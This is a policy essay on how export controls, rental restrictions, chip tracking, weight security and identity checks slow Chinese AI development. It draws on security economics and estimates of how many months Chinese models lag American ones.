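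How much this matters depends on how closely the layers are linked. If each of the six layers misses a violation half of the time and they are independent, all six miss it 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, of the time. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, but the two groups are independent of each other, the figure is 0.5², or 25 percent. The real figure is presumably between these two, so "largely independent" overstates how independent the six individual layers are.

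The two groups, technical checks and checks that rely on people, are closer to independent. A flaw in a chip doesn't stop an engineer from talking, and an engineer's loyalty doesn't make a power meter give the wrong reading. Evading one group can even increase the risk of being caught by the other. For example, to alter a chip secretly, a government needs designers and factory workers, any of whom might report it. The present export controls do little of this, because a smuggler who deceives Nvidia doesn't become easier for BIS to catch.

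Progress in AI could weaken both groups, however. Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, leaving fewer who could expose a violation. Models that are good at hacking could also find flaws in the chips and monitoring devices. Inspectors could use AI to look for the same flaws, but that would not make up for having fewer people who could expose a violation.

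## Is the aim to stop a rival or to slow it down?

The claim that one open path makes the other controls pointless assumes that the aim is denial, which means keeping a rival from getting a capability at all. A government may instead aim for cost imposition, which means making the capability more expensive, slower to get or smaller in scale. A barrier can then be worth having even if people regularly get past it.

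Suppose a Chinese company wants 100,000 advanced chips, and smugglers can deliver only 60,000, six months late and at 50 percent above the normal price. The controls have failed if the aim was denial, but they have still cut the company's planned computing power by 40 percent and made the rest late and expensive, which serves the aim of cost imposition. A second open route, such as renting, would reduce the shortfall, delay and extra expense, but would remove them only if it supplied as much computing power, as cheaply and quickly, as buying chips legally.

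### What US officials have said they want

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A lead can be larger or smaller, so a leaky control can still serve this aim. Three weeks later, when BIS introduced its first AI chip controls, it said they were meant to keep the technology from China's military and intelligence services, which is closer to denial.

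Stopping a rival and slowing it down need different tests. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes. That is a problem if some of the buyers do military work, but so few chips hardly affect the American lead.

In December 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more. A month later her department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its broadest set of controls.

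The Trump administration then tried to make China dependent on American chips. In July 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted to sell China enough of them to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". That December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, interprets the decision as an admission that cutting China off completely may be neither possible nor desirable. The November 2026 rule on rented computing moved policy back toward slowing China down.

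Many supporters of the controls never expected them to cut China off completely. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". Rasser also wants to ban the sale to China of all chips above a certain performance level. The two positions are compatible, because a government can refuse every such sale and still expect only to slow China down.

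Chatham House accepts that the aim is to slow China and gain time. DeepSeek, its main example of the controls failing, would be good evidence of failure if the aim were to stop China. It doesn't show that the controls failed to slow China, because the company might have built the same model sooner with more chips.

Its point about developers' growing efficiency is stronger, but James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security thinks it is incomplete. Reaching any given level of ability takes less computing each year, but going beyond the best existing models takes more. A country short of chips would therefore tend to stay some distance behind the leader, which is the result a policy of delay aims for.

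### A barrier only has to outlast the response

Engineers who protect nuclear sites assume an intruder can eventually get through any wall or safe. In *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001), Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories sets out the rule they use. Once an alarm goes off, the remaining barriers have to delay the intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive.

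For example, suppose an intruder needs 2 minutes to cut a fence, 3 to break down a door and 10 to open a safe, and the guards arrive 8 minutes after an alarm. An alarm on the door gives the guards 13 minutes, which is enough. An alarm that sounds only when the safe opens is useless. Replacing the fence with one that takes an hour to cut would achieve little if it had no alarm, because the guards wouldn't set out until the intruder reached the door. If there are no guards, the intruder eventually opens the safe, however strong it is.

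Applied to AI, the rule depends on what the response would be, and that differs a great deal between routes.

A company that secretly rents chips is the easiest to interrupt. If a training run takes 90 days and BIS finds the hidden customer on day 60, the cloud operator can shut the account before the run ends. The customer may have saved copies of the half-trained model, but it must find other chips to finish. Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's network also give security staff time to interrupt a theft, but once a full copy of the weights has left, they can't get it back.

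Similarly, customs officers can seize a crate of smuggled chips at Kuala Lumpur airport, but American officials can't collect it from a server room in Shenzhen. By then, they can only arrest the smugglers or blacklist the buyer, which makes the next shipment harder. The number of chips that arrive each year is therefore a better measure of chip controls than whether any arrive at all. Banning an imitator's accounts likewise stops further copying but leaves the imitator with the answers it has already collected.

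The leader can also use the extra time to build a better model or to prepare for the day when others have the current one. Software security is an example. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM 5.3, a free Chinese model, to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The time that matters here is between a fix becoming public and users installing it. A lead of several months in AI helps software makers find flaws before attackers do, but it doesn't protect users who are slow to update.

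### How long a delay does less computing mean?

A simple formula converts a shortage of computing into time. Suppose that the leader's computing grows g-fold each year and the rival has a fraction f of what the leader has now. The leader had that smaller amount t years ago, where gᵗ = 1/f. Solving for t gives:

years behind in computing = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

If g is 4, a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing is one year behind, and a rival with half is six months behind. Taking away a third of the rival's computing adds ln(1.5) ÷ ln(4) = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months, to its lag, however much it had to begin with.

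Fourfold annual growth is a reasonable estimate for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in early 2023 and that xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ about 23 months later. That is a nearly 17-fold increase, or 4.3-fold a year. If growth were slower, the same shortage would mean a longer delay. If g were 2, a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing would be two years behind.

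The fraction f is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If spending is a fair guide to computing power, f is below 0.1 and the two companies together are at least 20 months behind Anthropic.

Their models are not 20 months behind, though, and the formula is even further off for individual training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computing to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The formula would put Alibaba two and a half years behind, but Qwen3-Max came out 11 weeks after Grok 4 and scored about two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the top score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so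 two points is less than two months of progress.

The formula therefore measures a delay in computing, and a rival can make up much of that delay by using efficient methods or copying a better model's answers. The formula also assumes steady growth and a steady fraction, and it leaves out how a country uses its chips. A rival with few chips can put a large share of them into one impressive model. For this reason, RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that comparing the best models misses the larger American advantage in total computing capacity. A country with fewer chips can still match a model but will struggle to run as many copies of it.

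### Do restricted chips cost more?

A higher price has the same effect as a smaller supply if the buyer's budget is fixed. A company that pays 50 percent more per chip gets a third fewer chips, which by the formula delays it by three and a half months. If the price doubles, the delay is six months. These figures are upper limits, because chips are only part of the cost of a data center and few companies buy all their computing on the black market.

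Reported markups have been in that range. In June 2023 Reuters found dealers in Shenzhen asking $20,000 for Nvidia's A100, about twice the usual price. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with eight B200s were selling in China for about 50 percent more than similar machines in the United States. Both reports rely on dealers' asking prices, and large buyers may have negotiated lower ones.

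Rental prices have sometimes suggested the opposite. In September 2024 the Financial Times found small Chinese cloud companies charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American ones charged about $10. One explanation is that smuggling had made the chips plentiful. The essayist Gwern, asked about low chip prices in Chinese markets, attributed them mostly to weak demand. Since either leaky controls or weak demand could lower prices, a low price alone is weak evidence that controls are leaking. The A100 was also four years old by then.

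Rental prices offer some early evidence of the November 2026 rule's effects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the lost Chinese demand caused the fall, the rule has made computing slightly cheaper for everybody else. But a small change over less than a month could have other causes.

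Some of the losses come from chips being stuck in the wrong place, like the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Southeast Asia they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks there have put data center loans on hold. Those losses fall first on local operators, and on Chinese developers only if they can't find computing elsewhere.

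Idle hardware inside China is less clearly a result of the controls. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many of the data centers without knowing who would use them.

### Delayed models

The most direct evidence of delay comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in November. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, that month. One of the people said it was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the new limits on rented computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad.

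Moonshot has also canceled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At the B300 price, that would have paid for about 2,400 chips for a year. DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

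The "up to nine months" in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, comes from this. It is one company's forecast, and it is about copying answers rather than about chips.

AI developers often miss release dates for reasons unrelated to export controls, so Zhipu's delay alone is weak evidence that the controls slowed the company down. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

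### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), published one of the more careful estimates in May. It gave 35 models problems from 16 benchmarks and treated the results like a school exam, in which nobody knows in advance how able the students are or how hard the questions are. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is:

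p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then looks for the first American model to reach the same ability. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes mainly from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did nearly as well as the best American model on mathematics competitions, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across free models, putting them 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results are probably a better guide.

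CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar method in July. The table compares its result with several others. Some of these are for open models, which are again a rough guide to China's position.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | about 8 months |
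| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | about 6 months; 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek's researchers, October 2026 | DeepSeek and American | 3 to 6 months |

Even a single measurement can be read as two different lags. Epoch AI's lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, but at the usual 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Presumably the leading models had been improving faster than usual, so each month of lag covered more points.

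Kimi K3 upset many of these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests on building websites and other user interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the latest leading models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's lag may well have ranged from weeks at some tasks to many months at others.

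A lag of four to eight months for most purposes seems a reasonable summary. This estimate covers only released models, so it misses any lead in models that companies keep to themselves. It also doesn't measure the effect of the controls. Egypt Independent reports that experts blame limited capital as well as limited access to chips, and the American companies had a head start. There is no comparable China without export controls, so there is no sound way to work out how much of the lag each control caused.

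### Does delay backfire?

The most common objection, made by Jensen Huang, is that controls push China to build its own chips sooner. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, and that Huawei's founder wants China to be over 70 percent self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Rasser does not consider that date credible for the most advanced chips. The Chinese state has funded the industry since 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, so it would probably have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, though less urgently.

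If the objection is right, a delay now means a smaller lead later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have 40 percent of America's computing without controls. With controls, it has 20 percent until 2030 and 50 percent afterward, because its own industry has grown faster. If computing grows fourfold a year, the controls lengthen the American lead from about 8 months to 14 until 2030, then shorten it to 6. Whether six extra months now are worth losing two later depends on when the most important uses of AI arrive. Someone who expects them before 2030 should accept the trade, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades might not.

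The time gained may also go to waste. Rasser says the controls gain time, but "the question is what we do with that time". tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want American companies to use their lead to slow down and work on safety. They argue that the size of the gap during the slowdown is then what matters. A rival that relies on its own chips, data and staff would keep advancing while the leader paused, but one that relies on copying American models would soon have less to copy. Limits on distillation could therefore make a lead of a given size last longer during a slowdown. If the companies don't slow down, and nobody uses the months to fix software or prepare for misuse, the delay mostly benefits the companies' shareholders.

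The strongest objection is that some harms require only one successful attack. Raising the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $10,000 will discourage some criminals but not a well-funded gang. If the makers of a biological weapon get the model they need six months late, the delay helps their victims only if someone used it to prepare a vaccine or screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

### Which assets call for denial?

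Denial makes sense when one copy is enough to do the damage and few people hold it. This is true of the weights of the most capable unreleased models and of unpublished measurements of what makes a virus spread. Delay makes sense for chips and rented computing, because a rival needs them in quantity and getting fewer still holds it back. Delay also makes sense for answers copied from a model, ordinary training data and most know-how, which are too widely available to withhold completely.

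Denial is unusually practical for lithography machines, and it serves a policy of delay. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones. They are enormous and need constant servicing, and a buyer can't copy them as it could a file. Keeping all of them out of China limits how good China's AI chips are and how many Huawei can produce, although China can still make some.

An asset can also move from one group to the other as it ages. The owner of a secret model, for example, has to protect its weights only until a free model matches it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding methods of attacking encryption. Similarly, each company needs to keep them secret at least until it has switched its own systems to the newer standards, and longer if other organizations are slower to switch.

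## Should effort go to the weakest layer or to a new one?

A government that wants to raise a rival's costs can spend its next dollar strengthening a control that rivals already get past or building one where none exists. Economists have studied a version of this choice since the 1980s, mostly to explain why people who share a defense often fail to build enough of it.

### The lowest point of the wall

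Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a shared good add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer found that contributions fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than when they add up, and by more under the best-shot rule. Someone who contributes too little under the weakest-link rule lowers their own protection too, so they can't rely on others to make up the shortfall.

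Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares the rules to ways of defending a city. If the builders work together on one wall, their total effort matters. If each builds a separate stretch of the wall, the enemy attacks the lowest one. If there are several complete walls, only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each party chooses an effort x, which costs it c per unit, and gets a benefit v if the defense holds:

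payoff = (chance that the defense holds) × v − c × x

The chance that a defense works can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Each party has a limit beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile, and parties with more to gain have higher limits. Suppose chips pass through three countries with limits of 10, 6 and 2. If their efforts added up, the country with the limit of 10 would supply all 10 and the others nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, each country supplies at most 2, because any effort above the lowest level is wasted. Adding a fourth country can't raise that maximum, and would lower it if the new country's limit were below 2.

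Smuggling through Southeast Asia is closer to the weakest-link rule, since a smuggler can pick the country with the laxest checks. Chatham House similarly warned that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between jurisdictions. American money may therefore achieve more if spent on customs officers in the least willing country than on more checks in the most willing one.

The three countries could also settle at 1 or at nothing, because none gains by doing more than the others. Varian points out that a legal standard of care can help by giving everyone the same level to aim for.

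*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) adds an attacker who needs to win on only one front, while the defender has to hold them all. With many fronts, the defender gains nothing from the contest, even with an advantage on each front, and sometimes gives up without a fight.

A simple version shows why. Assume that each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the money spent there. If a defender spends $100 million on a single front and an attacker spends $25 million, the attacker has a 20 percent chance of winning. If both sides spread the same money evenly over four fronts, the attacker still has a 20 percent chance on each, but a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of winning at least one. If the attacker instead put all $25 million into one of the four fronts, against the defender's $25 million there, its chance would be only 50 percent.

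Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, ran experiments on this kind of contest and found that attackers usually went for one target even when, in theory, they should have attacked all of them. An attacker who concentrates on one target is easier to counter, provided the defender can see which target it is and still has resources to respond.

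The assumption that losing one front means losing everything fits model weights much better than chips, because a thief needs to steal the weights only once, while a rival needs many chips.

### Waiting to see where the attacks come

Defenders often don't know which route is weakest. Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this in a model they call the iterated weakest link. The defender knows what each defense costs but can only guess what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it.

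Their real-world example is British bank cards. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Criminals then copied British cards and used them in foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases made without presenting a card, such as online purchases, rose much more than the banks had forecast.

Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for each of two defenders facing 25 possible attacks. One had to build all its defenses at the start, while the other could add some later.

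| Uncertainty about the attacker's costs | Defenses, if all must come first | Rounds with an attack | Defenses at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Level 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| Level 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Level 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At level 1, the defender who can wait suffers more attacks but gets a 53 percent return on its security spending, compared with 31 percent for one who has to decide everything in advance, because it wastes less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. At level 4, the defender who has to decide in advance does best to build no defenses, while the one who can respond later still benefits from defending.

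BIS has in effect followed the waiting strategy. It restricted chip sales in October 2022, Chinese companies turned to renting chips, and BIS restricted renting in November 2026. But four years is a very long round when a leading model is out of date within one. Chinese developers had time to train several generations of models on rented chips, and they keep those models.

Waiting also makes sense only if each attack does limited damage and the defender notices it. In the Böhme and Moore example, an attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. A shipment of smuggled servers roughly fits that pattern, but a theft of weights doesn't, because the owner may lose the whole asset at once and never find out. Böhme and Moore also warn that their model ignores the harm that weak security does to the public, so waiting might be right for an AI company's own profits and still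 leave everyone else exposed.

### What closing a route is worth

Suppose, in this invented example, a rival has $3 billion to spend and the chips it wants have a list price of $30,000. It can rent computing power for 1.1 times the list price, smuggle chips for 1.5 times, or buy equivalent domestic chips for 2.5 times. If it spends everything on renting, it gets the use of about 91,000 chips.

Ending smuggling alone would change nothing, because the rival is renting. Closing rental raises the rival's lowest price to 1.5, which cuts its purchase to about 67,000 chips. After that, further spending on policing rental achieves nothing, and the effort should move to stopping smuggling. If both routes close, the price rises to 2.5 and the rival gets 40,000 chips.

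A barrier on both routes avoids this back-and-forth. If better checks on buyers raised the prices of renting and smuggling by 0.8 each, the cheapest option would cost 1.9, more than if rental were closed completely. The ownership checks in the November rule are such a barrier, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that they apply to foreign chip factories as well as to exporters and data centers. But one convincing front company can defeat the check on both routes.

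So far in the example, the rival can get as many chips as it can pay for, but each real route has a limit. Suppose the rival wants 100,000 chips and can rent up to 60,000, smuggle up to 30,000 and get up to 40,000 from domestic factories. It uses the cheapest source first.

| Change | Rented | Smuggled | Domestic | Total | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.36 |
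| Smuggling halved | 60,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 1.51 |
| Rental halved | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 1.78 |
| Both halved | 30,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 | 1.83 |
| Rental closed | 0 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 2.07 |

Halving smuggling now hurts the rival even though renting is cheaper, because the rival already rents all the chips it can. For each smuggled chip the defender stops, the rival must buy a domestic one at an extra cost of 1.0 times the list price. Replacing a rented chip costs an extra 1.4 times the list price. If a team of investigators could stop either 1,000 rented chips or 2,000 smuggled ones, it should target the smuggled ones, because replacing them would cost the rival an extra 2,000 times the list price, compared with 1,400 for the rented ones. Once the domestic supply runs out, the rival can't replace lost chips at any price.

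Chinese companies seem to face such limits. They use all three sources at once, and they ordered more than two million H200s as soon as they thought they could get them. Partly closing off any one source would therefore probably help at least a little.

These limits can change, though. When rental closes, smugglers can charge more, and some will expand. A closure can also push rivals onto a little-used route, such as data centers in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad.

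### When another layer makes things worse

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. He argued that leaders feel pressure after a disaster to show they are doing something, and that adding forces is the simplest and most tempting response. Congress is under similar pressure now, after the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, although the main chip bills predate it.

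Sagan gave three ways in which extra protection can reduce security. One is a shared fault, where an added guard helps a thief get past all the others. If each guard has a 50 percent chance of stopping a thief and a 1 percent chance of being dishonest and letting the thief in, a thief facing one guard succeeds about half of the time. With six guards, the thief's chance of success falls to 7.3 percent, but with twelve it rises to 11.4 percent, because the extra guards add little protection and each might be dishonest. The same could happen at an AI company that keeps giving more security staff and contractors access to the systems around its weights.

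People also shirk when they think someone else will do the work. Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability* that shirking alone can make a system with more backups less reliable than one with fewer. If an inspector working alone misses 10 percent of bad shipments, but two inspectors who rely on each other miss 40 percent each, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. A chip order can pass through a manufacturer, a distributor, a data center and BIS, and each may assume that one of the others has checked the buyer carefully.

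Sagan's remaining concern is overcompensation, meaning that people who feel safer take bigger risks. For example, BIS might approve more chip sales because the chips carry trackers, and end up with more diversion than before.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the practical question is whether these effects are strong enough, at the number of guards sites actually have, to cancel the benefit of adding more. He also asked whether some things make each guard more effective as the force grows. His reply applies well to AI controls, some of which are far from having too many layers. A company with twelve overlapping checks might do better with six, but until November one seller's judgment was often the main barrier stopping a Southeast Asian front company from getting 10,000 chips.

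Much of the burden of a new layer falls on lawful users. Exporters wait for licenses, and foreign customers may turn to other suppliers. BIS also issued the November rule without first asking for public comment, so companies could not point out mistakes beforehand. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that Washington overrates hardware controls and risks weakening American companies with them. It recommends putting more effort into the places where people reach and misuse AI, such as cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. The paper compares AI to malware, which spreads whatever anyone does. That comparison fits free models much better than a data center with 100,000 chips.

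### Five places to spend more

Most of the pending laws are in one package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed a group of chip bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century but had not yet passed this one, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests the president may have to bargain over it.

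One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. BIS has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would not end any sales that are now legal, but it would stop a president from offering those chips in trade talks. That has some value because a single deal with Beijing could otherwise loosen several controls at once.

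The table compares the other two bills with three measures outside the package.

| Option | Main effect | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| More BIS investigators | Mends gaps in smuggling and rental controls | Taxpayers | A Senate committee favors more money |
| Chip location checks | Mends the smuggling gap, but moves some traffic to renting | Chipmakers and data centers | Chip Security Act, in the defense package |
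| Limits on chipmaking machines | Narrows the domestic route | Equipment makers | MATCH Act, in the defense package |
| Stronger weight security | Adds barriers in sequence against theft | AI developers | Voluntary |
| Identity checks for model access | Mends a gap in controls on copying, but moves traffic to laxer developers and resellers | Developers and their customers | Voluntary |

**More investigators** look like the best value. If an investigator costs $250,000 a year, a guess that includes travel and support, 100 more would cost $25 million a year. That is the price of about 830 advanced chips, or less than a quarter of one percent of the $11 billion trade that Nanos and colleagues estimate for 2026. Investigators can look for both smugglers and hidden cloud customers, so the money isn't tied to one route. They could also do a lot in the United States. Nanos and colleagues believe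 re-export from there is the largest source of the chips reaching China, though some of those chips may be licensed H200s.

Critics of hardware controls would say this puts more money into a policy that is already failing. Extra staff alone can't help if senior officials stop an investigation. BIS would also need time to hire and train people, while a shipment of servers takes days.

**Location checks** would let BIS detect when a chip has left the place it was sold to. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections of the building, statements by the company, and signals from the chip.

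The signals could work by timing. A trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. To cheat, they would have to extract the secret key from each chip and leave it in a device in Malaysia.

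The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Foster has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's later actions support him. On November 30 it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track its chips for government audits.

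The bill's weakness is that Commerce may choose an easier method. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits, which needn't be a surprise. If a tenth of a site's servers are missing, an inspector who arrives unannounced and checks 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of finding a gap (1 − 0.9²⁰), but an operator who knows the date can borrow servers to fill the racks.

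Even a perfect tracker would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a chip that serves ByteDance from Johor is at its declared location. Location checks are therefore much more useful alongside the November rule than they would have been a year ago, when a smuggler's customer could have rented chips instead. They also would not find the chips that are already in China.

**Limits on chipmaking machines** target domestic chip production, the route that sets the ceiling in the price example. As long as the rival can get enough domestic chips, it never pays more than 2.5 times the list price, however well BIS polices smuggling and renting. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to match the American controls. An earlier draft banned servicing restricted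 machines in China outright. The negotiated version would instead require companies to get American permission, so the effect now depends on how often BIS grants it.

ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments may resent a deadline set in Washington. China objected in July, when Congress moved to put the three bills into the defense package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it could respond by restricting mineral exports again. The act's benefit would also come slowly, more in the early 2030s than next year, because factories can keep using the machines they have.

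**Weight security** adds barriers in sequence, and it is the layer where waiting for the first attack makes the least sense. But better security at one developer does little against a thief who would accept any leading model. Varian's standard of care therefore applies here, and requiring a minimum level of security from every leading developer would achieve more than an excellent system at one.

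Companies object that this would slow their research and still not stop a determined government. But its main benefit would be keeping dangerous models away from criminals, which chip controls can't do, rather than holding back China.

Identity checks for people who use advanced models would make it harder to run thousands of false accounts. They appeal even to some opponents of chip controls, including the International Center for Law & Economics. BIS might be able to require the checks under the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, according to IAPS.

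Some people have good reasons not to give an AI company their passport, so a developer might check identity only for accounts that send very large numbers of requests. Imitators could get around that rule the same ways they get around today's account limits. If all the leading American developers adopted it, an imitator could still learn from free models, but would learn less from them.
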